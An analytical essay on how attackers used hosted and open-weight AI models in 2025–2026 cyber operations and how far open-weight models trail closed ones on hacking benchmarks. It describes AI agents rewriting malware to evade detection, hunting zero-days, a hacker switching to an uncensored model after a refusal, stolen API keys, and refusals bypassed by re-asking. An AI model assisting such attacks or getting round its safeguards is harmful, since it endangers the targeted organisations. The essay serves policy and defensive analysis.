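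Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025, state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Gemini mostly to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer. A Chinese group posed as a security researcher and asked for plans to test specific American systems. Google disabled the accounts and said no group had gained an ability that fundamentally changed the threat.

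By 2026 attackers were getting much more out of hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Their AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and kept rewriting it until the products no longer recognised it. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another operation, a group in China that included two undergraduates had Claude search for unknown flaws in network equipment around the clock. The search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

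Criminals did some of the widest damage. Anthropic links several of them to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. That is far more organisations than all the known test breaches combined reached.

All these attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no attacks that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits Mythos's safeguards for this. The company benefits from reporting no misuse of its best-protected models, and it may have missed some. Still, these attacks weaken the argument that the danger comes from whoever has the strongest model, because the attackers used weaker ones.

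It also means attackers may soon not need a closed model for such work. The lone hacker used Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 already matched a later version in CAISI's tests. An OALABS editor thought people could probably repeat the whole campaign with a less restrictive model such as Kimi.

### Stolen accounts and criminal AI services

Attackers often use hosted models through someone else's account. Software that calls a hosted model sends an API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. Whoever steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the provider records that use under the customer's name.

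In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used other people's access keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. He wrote a scanner to find keys in publicly available software packages, then rotated among the working ones so that his requests mixed with those of the real owners. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that he had broken into at least 14. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from one victim. The lone hacker had copied a software developer's entire Claude installation from a hacked server, and its logs contain both men's work.

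Saxe argued that attackers held back because they feared leaving a record with the provider. A stolen account reduces that fear, because the record points to somebody else. The provider can still read the requests and see the targets, which is how Anthropic could describe the activist's campaign in detail. But an attacker who only wants to hide his identity has less reason to download a model than Saxe's argument suggests.

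It is hard to tell how easily attackers can get working keys. For *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein (2026) collected 647 AI keys from files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. Only three still worked, but most of the files were old, and she suspects that providers search the same site and cancel the keys they find. Thieves who collect fresh credentials do much better. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that an operation named Zerofot gathered 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 machines in seven weeks of 2026, including some for Gemini and OpenAI's models. Zerofot's operator had built its scanner with Codex and Claude Code.

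Other attackers buy access from criminal AI services, whose advertising is unreliable about which models they use. The sellers of Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit, described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and Google shut down the accounts it used. Attacks made with Xanthorox were therefore hosted misuse, not the self-run misuse that its advertising implied.

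Anthropic also describes the reverse deception, in which a group sold what it said was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their passwords. So neither sellers' nor buyers' claims are reliable evidence of which model was used.

Some criminal services rely on open-weight models. Fishbein writes that products such as WormGPT and GhostGPT are either altered open-weight models or jailbroken versions of commercial ones, and that they are much less capable than frontier models. She also describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which sells access to models on other people's unprotected servers. Many of these servers run Ollama, a program for using open-weight models. Earlier surveys had found more than 175,000 Ollama servers open to anyone on the internet.

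An attacker who uses such a server needs no hardware of his own and leaves no record with a model provider. His attack therefore counts as self-run misuse here, even though somebody else downloaded the weights. These servers partly answer the objection that criminals can't afford to run open-weight models, though few of them could run one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The trade in this stolen computing power doesn't prove that anybody has used it to hack a company, because criminals could be using it for spam or ordinary chat.

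### Open-weight models on a company's servers

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an unusually detailed account of an attacker who relied on DeepSeek. The attacker, a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, connected the model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on a computer. He sent it orders through Telegram.

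In one session DeepSeek looked for a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers and one target with a vulnerable version, but that target's settings blocked the exploit. DeepSeek then dropped Langflow as not worth more effort, compared ten kinds of product, and chose n8n, a tool for automating office work, which had 25,209 exposed systems in China. In a sample of about 100, it found three with vulnerable versions. The published exploit needed a web form that anyone could open, but the forms on those systems required a login, so this attack also failed.

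The hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, in attacks that Unit 42 describes as manual and separate from those involving DeepSeek. Every confirmed compromise came from these manual attacks, although *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) introduces the case as one in which a hacker used AI models to compromise systems in Asia.

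A closed model may even have contributed to the hacker's successful attacks. He had given OpenAI's Codex access to the folders where he developed his exploits, and Unit 42 considers the overlap with those attacks notable. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so it could not confirm what the model did. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was his.

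The hacker sent his requests to DeepSeek's own service, so he could have worked the same way if DeepSeek had never published any weights, and DeepSeek could have logged his requests and cut him off. Unit 42 thinks he settled on DeepSeek because it had few safety controls and because the Western providers' controls had probably got in his way. If so, the problem was how DeepSeek ran its service.

Similarly, the malware LameHug queries Qwen 2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, for help as it searches an infected computer and steals data. Fishbein reports that the requests go to Hugging Face's hosted service, whose free tier requires no credit card. Hugging Face did not develop Qwen, but it could refuse the requests.

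### When nobody knows the model or its host

Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied AI conversations and working files that hackers had accidentally exposed online. One Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to break into small apps that run inside Telegram. When his model resisted, he switched to an uncensored one, which complied. It found real flaws and, in at least one case, copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

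This is a clear example of substitution. It may also be self-run misuse, since uncensored models are usually open-weight models with the refusals removed. But Talos does not name the model or say whether the hacker ran it himself or paid a service for it.

State-linked groups are more important, but it is even less clear which models they use. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. The researchers could not always identify the model, but they said DeepSeek's models are generally popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are customisable.

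The reference to customising suggests, but doesn't establish, that some groups run the weights themselves. It's also unclear how much the AI contributed to the doubling, because the groups may have gained people, money or new orders over the same period. If TeamT5 is right about both the increase and its cause, this is the strongest evidence so far that open-weight models have increased the number of attacks. Whether providers could have stopped any of them depends on where the models ran.

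At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from Accenture and Google Cloud said attackers are turning to open-weight models to get around the restrictions on closed ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, suggested that an attacker running a complex operation would rather not do it where somebody might be watching. Both companies investigate many intrusions and may know of cases they cannot publish. But the article doesn't include any attacker's name or details of where anyone ran a model, so the researchers' view is an informed opinion about a trend and adds no cases to a count of attacks.

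Posts on criminal forums are even weaker evidence. The Russian-language discussions of how to jailbreak GLM-5.2 show that hackers were interested in it. Some may have used it, but people on forums also boast, repeat rumours and advertise.

In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but their own errors probably interfered with the plan. Google told the tool's developer, and a fix is available.

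Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google did not believe the group had used Gemini and could not identify the model. Google can search its own records for signs of such work, but not those of Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and nobody has records for a downloaded model. The case shows that criminals can find new flaws with AI, but because the model is unknown, it supports neither side of the dispute over closed and open-weight models.

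The table sorts the main cases by who was running the model.

| Attacker | Model | Who ran it | How the case came to light | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Lone hacker, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, some GPT-5.2 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Files on a hacked server | At least 14 companies breached |
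| Russian-speaking spies, 2025–26 | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's investigation | Theft of email, identity records and drone technology |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Claude, through stolen keys | Anthropic | Anthropic's investigation | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek; possibly Codex | DeepSeek; OpenAI | Files the agent exposed by mistake | DeepSeek's attempts failed; manual attacks took data from three organisations |
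| Users of LameHug | Qwen 2.5-Coder | Hugging Face | Analysis of the malware | Tool for stealing data |
| Spanish-speaking hacker | An uncensored model | Unknown | Files exposed by mistake | At least one database copied |
| Chinese state-linked groups, 2026 | DeepSeek and others; not always identifiable | Unknown | TeamT5's research | Number of attacks more than doubled |
| Criminal group, May 2026 | Unknown; probably not Gemini | Unknown | Google's investigation | Zero-day exploit; mass attack probably failed |

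This table simplifies the attacks, because many attackers use more than one model. The hacker in Zhuhai had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that an attacker may use different models at different stages of an operation, and a provider normally sees only the stages that use its own models.

### How visibility bias shapes the record

A provider that discovers an attack through its service can publish details from its logs, as Anthropic does in its threat reports. No provider has such logs when attackers download a model's weights and run it themselves. The victim may notice the break-in, but the commands look much the same whichever model wrote them. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell from its records which model had attacked it. Investigators can usually identify a self-run model only if they obtain the attacker's files,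 through the attacker's mistake, an arrest or a seized server.

Invented figures show how far this can distort a count. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns through hosted models in a year and another 100 on their own machines. Their mistakes expose 2% of each kind, and providers independently find and publish 10% of the hosted ones. The expected number of public cases is then:

*hosted: 100 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 12*

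*self-run: 100 × 0.02 = 2*

The public record would contain six times as many hosted campaigns, although the true numbers were equal.

Providers' own totals have the same problem. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can produce a matching figure for downloaded models, because people can run them without an account. The total also doesn't measure the number of attacks, since one attacker may use many accounts and some banned users may never have broken into anything. It could also rise because Anthropic got better at detecting misuse.

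Cases exposed by attackers' mistakes allow a fairer comparison, because they don't depend on a provider's logs. Cisco's collection is the largest such sample, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in it used mostly closed models. Files from the lone hacker's server also show the use of closed models, and those from the hacker in Zhuhai show an open-weight model used through its developer's service. So visibility bias probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, and many attackers did prefer hosted models, at least until the middle of 2026.

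This sample is also biased. Talos explains that cloud-based models leave logs of prompts on the computers where people run applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Someone who searches for those files will mostly find users of closed models. Agents that use downloaded models can also keep records, as Hermes Agent did in Zhuhai, but researchers have to know what to look for.

Careless attackers are also more likely to appear in the sample than careful ones. An attacker who runs a model privately to avoid a provider's logs may be less likely to leave files on an open server. Skilled spies would then be the most likely to run their own models and the hardest to catch doing it.

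The number of exposed campaigns is also small. If a quarter of all campaigns were self-run and every campaign was equally likely to be exposed, the chance that ten exposed campaigns would include no self-run ones would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Ten hosted cases in a row would therefore be fairly good evidence that self-run campaigns were not in the majority, but weak evidence that they were rare.

How cases are selected also affects how dangerous the attackers look. Anthropic concludes from its cases that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Talos found that novices could build working tools but struggled to get much further, while experts achieved far more with the same kind of help. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, whereas Talos studied whatever hackers had left exposed, including their failures. The lone hacker shows that a beginner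 can do serious damage with a hosted model, but he may not be typical.

The public cases show at least that people have used hosted closed models to steal data from dozens of organisations and that existing safeguards did not stop them in time. Nobody has yet published a well-documented example of self-run misuse, so those who believe it is already the larger problem carry some of the burden of proof. But the public record can't be used to determine the ratio of hosted to self-run attacks, which is needed to compare the total harm from each.

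The known cases also reflect which models attackers had at the time. The lone hacker began in February 2026 and the recovered session from Zhuhai took place in May, both before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Anthropic's latest cases end in August, just as the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared. Attackers' earlier preference for hosted models may be a poor guide to what they will choose once a downloaded model can do the same work.

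## How far open-weight models trail in hacking tests

Whether attackers move to downloaded models depends partly on how good those models are. Testers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in months. Most estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months, but they depend on the tasks tested, how long the models have to try them, and which date the testers count from.

### How to calculate a lag

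An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that did as well or better. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI's figure of "four to seven months" comes mainly from these two comparisons.

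The lag also grows each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this for general ability rather than hacking. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the first closed model with an equal score was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Someone who downloads the best open-weight model after its release day is therefore further behind than the lag at release suggests.

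### AISI's July study

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking weak encryption, or reverse-engineering a program. It sorted the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

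GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels, including expert, though that level had only eight tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task.

The long attack took place in The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long task.

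V4-Pro did much worse on the range. It fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a Claude model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new. V4-Pro's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months. AISI's headline figure better describes the lag of the best open-weight model than that of open-weight models in general.

AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. An attacker might give the range more weight, since breaking into a company usually takes many steps. The longer lag on the range is consistent with Irregular's finding that GLM-5.2 did better on self-contained tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended searches for flaws.

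Safeguards barely hindered the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer a program, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again. The open-weight models were also cheaper.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Same | Same | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
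| Same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These figures use the prices that developers advertise for their own services. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of releasing weights, notes that AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so what it paid may differ. The comparison of short tasks also leaves out every task that only one of the two models could reliably solve. Finally, a lower price per run does not necessarily make an attack cheaper. An attacker could make 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs would not help if V4-Pro got stuck early every time.

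Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. AISI acknowledged that this left a large gap in the study, because nobody could yet say whether open-weight developers would repeat the jumps on the same schedule.

### A lag measured in hours of expert work

Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, found a similar lag using a different method. Peters, whose work led to the group's formation, explains that it applied METR's method for measuring AI models to hacking and based the results on a study with ten security professionals. The method estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, known as the model's time horizon.

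*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the research, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5 (the predecessor of GLM-5.2), 5.7 months behind closed frontier models. The study used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had time horizons of about three hours.

The study also found that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. That the two figures are the same is probably a coincidence, but together they give an idea of how much weaker the open-weight model was:

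*closed model's time horizon ÷ open-weight model's time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

When the lag equals the doubling time, the closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the open-weight model can. Progress may be faster than Lyptus found. UK AISI's pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. If ability doubles every 4.5 months, a lag of 5.7 months means the closed model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. So the gap in capability can grow even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind.

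### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and beat it in both tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran jointly. It was still far behind the best closed models, especially at writing exploits.

The exploit test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches. It might first crash the program, then read and change its memory at will, then take over the order in which it carries out instructions. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can make the program run any code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

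K3 never reached the last stage in 41 tries, while the best closed models reached it 20 times on average. K3's result is unlikely to be bad luck, because if the tasks were equally hard, a model with even a 7% chance at each would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The partial credit in K3's score is worth little to an attacker who wants control of a machine.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, succeeding in three of ten runs, and that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two. K3 appeared 100 days after Mythos Preview, so the lag measured by the first complete attack was only a little over three months. By July,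 however, the two best closed models were completing the attack in six and seven of ten runs, and no open-weight model was near that.

Reliability matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If K3 really has a one-in-ten chance per run, seven runs give it a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷). A failed run has no consequences on the range, but on a real network it might alert somebody.

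The two institutes called their results preliminary. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that K3's overall hacking score is quite uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. This caveat does little to weaken the result of 0 out of 41.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain why K3 did well on general tests and so badly on exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that collected its models' answers would get plenty of programming and general knowledge but very few exploits. A model trained on those answers would have the same gap.

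The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, filters on closed models, besides refusing attackers directly, keep some hacking skill out of the open-weight models that rivals train on the closed models' answers. But the accusation is unproven, and GLM-5.2 also failed to achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks. A simpler explanation for both models' results is that closed models had only recently become good at writing whole exploits, and the open-weight developers hadn't caught up yet.

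### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models caught up considerably over the next few months. In September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of its attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. GLM-5.3 looked less impressive in Irregular's tests a month later. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment.

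These results conflict less than they seem to. Irregular did not give the two models identical scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than the model Anthropic used for comparison. An open-weight model that is four or five months behind can nearly match a closed model from the first half of the year and still score far below one from the autumn.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index in October, trails closed models by 6-7 months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Mythos Preview (April) scores 165, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

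Mantell and Stewart's estimate of six to seven months is longer than NIST's estimate of about four months for the same model, mostly because they count back from October, although Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The first closed models to reach GLM-5.3's score came out in April, so the usual method, which counts from release, gives a lag of between four and five months.

The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. AISI built three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. The defences included real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, and AISI also disabled the weaker ways of logging in, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. On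 the small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

Ten runs are too few to rank the two models. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and for two in ten the range is about 3% to 56%. It is fair to call the models "comparable," but Mythos 5 could still be somewhat better or somewhat worse.

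Mythos 5 was released in June and the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". This partly answers the question its July study left open, because an open-weight model has now matched a closed model released after the spring jumps. Closed models have since advanced, however, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed Zero Energy, the hardest of the three ranges, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete.

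K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak it. Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), but this evidently did not stop it from attacking networks. The ranges may depend more on persistence and known weaknesses than on new exploits. If so, K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 there and still be much worse at writing exploits.

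A successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. At a 30% success rate, and if failed attacks cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 for each network compromised, which is a trivial sum for a criminal.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model it equalled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
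| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Frontier closed models, by time horizon | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months in October; 4–5 at release |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | Leading American models | About 4 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ, and what they all miss

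How far open-weight models trail depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long one, and K3 could finish a simulated network attack but could not yet write a complete exploit for Chrome. A model's hacking can also lag behind its other skills. By Moonshot AI's own figures, K3.1 Pro beats GPT-6 Astra at programming tasks, 65.7% to 58.2%, yet it failed on the cyber range that GPT-6 Astra completed. A general estimate of the gap, such as Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026, is therefore a poor substitute for a test of hacking.

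Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million on the tasks it had failed, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than the entire lag. Some of it may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. A larger budget changes the lag only if it helps open-weight and closed models by different amounts. AISI's check with 50 million tokens suggests that it helps both equally on short tasks, but nobody has published a similar check for long attacks.

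Testers may also get less out of open-weight models than a determined attacker would. AISI did not specially tune its set-up for them, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their best performance. The software that passes a model information and carries out its commands can substantially affect the results. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, as many as some set-ups using closed models, while Claude Opus solved 35 using Graphistry's own software. An attacker can spend months improving such software for one downloaded model, knowing that nobody can change or withdraw the model.

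Memorised answers could inflate scores. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. If a model saw a published flaw and its exploit during training, a good result on that flaw is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. Closed models may have the same problem, so memorisation could make the measured lag either too small or too large.

None of the ranges had people defending them, and on AISI's networks a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI models tend to be noisy attackers and fairly easy to detect. A model that completes a range in three runs of ten might do far worse against a company with a good security team. The results are therefore a better guide to which models are ahead than to how dangerous any of them is.

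The published lag starts when a closed model is released, so it leaves out models that developers keep to themselves. OpenAI's research model, for example, was breaking into Hugging Face in July though it had never been on sale. The best model inside a company must therefore be further ahead of the best downloadable model than the published lag shows, but outsiders don't know how much further.

The other omission favours the closed models. According to Faisal, AISI switched off the closed model's safeguards in December, as in the Kimi K3 tests, whereas K3.1 Pro ran just as Moonshot offers it to customers. This is a fair way to compare the models' capabilities but a poor guide to what a criminal could get from each as a paying customer.

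### What each side can infer from the lag

Every test here supports the claim that the most capable hacking models are closed, and only closed models have so far completed Zero Energy. That is a fair point for people who see the frontier developers as the main danger. If a new kind of AI attack depends on the very best model, it will probably appear first at one of those companies or among its customers. But test scores don't measure who carries out attacks, and the attackers known to have used Claude did their damage with its less capable models.

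For those attackers, the lag matters only until an open-weight model is good enough for the job. By June, GLM-5.2 had reached the level of Opus 4.5, the lone hacker's main model. Closed models have improved since then, but that makes no difference to someone planning the same kind of break-in. This is the strongest argument against open weights that the figures support. GLM-5.3 has since gone further, producing working exploits for recently fixed Firefox flaws in an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

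The lag can also be used to forecast, though with more caution. GPT-6 Astra was available by October, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model that can complete Zero Energy should appear by about May 2027. Martin quotes the NCSC's view that today's closed frontier "is likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". The forecast could fail if closed developers make another sudden jump in capability, or if open-weight developers start withholding their best hacking models.

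AISI describes the lag of four to seven months as preparation time, and that is long enough to find and fix many flaws. Uren's conclusion that the narrow gap made arguing over access to Mythos pointless therefore goes too far. But the lag helps only defenders who have access to the closed models and the staff to install the fixes. A hospital that takes a year to replace an old system will still be running it when open-weight models catch up.

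*Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the lag between releases from the delay attackers face, which is the time a skilled attacker needs to find an adequate substitute by any route. An attacker with a stolen account may not have to wait at all, while one who has to rent machines, set up a model with trillions of weights and build the software around it may wait months after the download becomes available.

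None of these studies compares open-weight models with closed models that have their safeguards on, though that comparison would matter most to an attacker who can't get round the safeguards or into a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's public model blocked every multi-stage attack at the first prompt in the company's own tests, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. For such an attacker, the most capable hacking model available may already be an open-weight one, even though it is five months behind.

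## Whether open-weight hacking ability has turned into damage

Since 28 August 2026, anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3, a model that can write working exploits by itself. There is still little public evidence that attackers have done serious harm with it. People who thought the danger was exaggerated see this as support for their view, while those who warned of it can reply that attackers need time. Attackers also need much more than a capable model to do serious harm.

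### From a capable model to a harmful attack

In April, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in his newsletter, Interconnects. It lists what someone would need to use a model like Mythos: the weights, software that gives the model tools, and the computing power to run it. An attacker with all three would still have to take several more steps to harm anyone.

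| Step | What AI does for the attacker | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Very little | Rent, buy or steal the use of enough chips |
| Supporting software | Writes much of the code | Test it and keep it working |
| A vulnerable target | Searches for exposed systems and writes exploits | Pick victims worth the trouble |
| Delivery | Writes convincing messages and builds web pages | Get the exploit to the victim |
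| Staying undetected | Rewrites malware that security products recognise | Avoid setting off alerts on a live network |
| Profit | Estimates what stolen data is worth | Collect the money and keep it |

AI probably saves attackers the most work in finding a vulnerable target and writing the exploit, which used to take an expert a long time. It helps less with staying hidden and making money from the attack, but some attackers don't need to do both. Spies don't need to make money, and someone who only wants to shut down a hospital doesn't need to stay hidden for long.

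Speeding up one step of an attack helps only until another step becomes the slowest. Suppose a gang can write exploits for two victims a month, deliver them to 20 and negotiate ransoms with five. It can complete two attacks a month. If AI lets it write exploits for 50 victims, it can complete five, because it can't negotiate with more. If AI also lets it negotiate with 20, it can complete 20.

Lambert stresses that an exploit is one of several steps in an attack. Joshua Saxe expects a bigger change than Lambert does, because an agent can help with most of those steps. AI has been able to help with scams and other deception for a few years, but Saxe notes in his July essay that attackers have not completely revolutionised their operations with it, which is some evidence for a slower change.

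### How much hardware an attacker needs

Lambert guessed in April that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. Saxe wrote in June that GLM-5.2 would run on eight H200s, a later chip with more memory. The estimates differ so much mainly because the models differ in size. Lambert assumed that Mythos had about 8 trillion weights, roughly twice as many as the leading closed models before it, though he asked readers not to take his figures as fact. He put the largest open-weight models of the time at about 1 trillion.

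A rough formula connects a model's size to the number of chips:

*chips needed ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory per chip*

At one byte per weight, a model with 8 trillion weights takes up 8,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 100 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, hold about 1,130 gigabytes, enough for a model of about a trillion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, would need about 20 H200s. These GPU counts are minimums because a model also needs working memory, though compressing the weights to less than a byte each would lower them.

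Lambert's figures come to $100 per chip per day. H200s may cost more, but at that price Saxe's machine would cost $800 a day, or about $24,000 a month. An ordinary ransomware gang could pay that, and it might need the machine for only a few days. Lambert's would cost $300,000 a month, which a government or a very rich gang could pay. Lambert concluded that a model like Mythos would strengthen the best attackers without arming every teenager on the internet, which was reasonable for a model of the size he had in mind.

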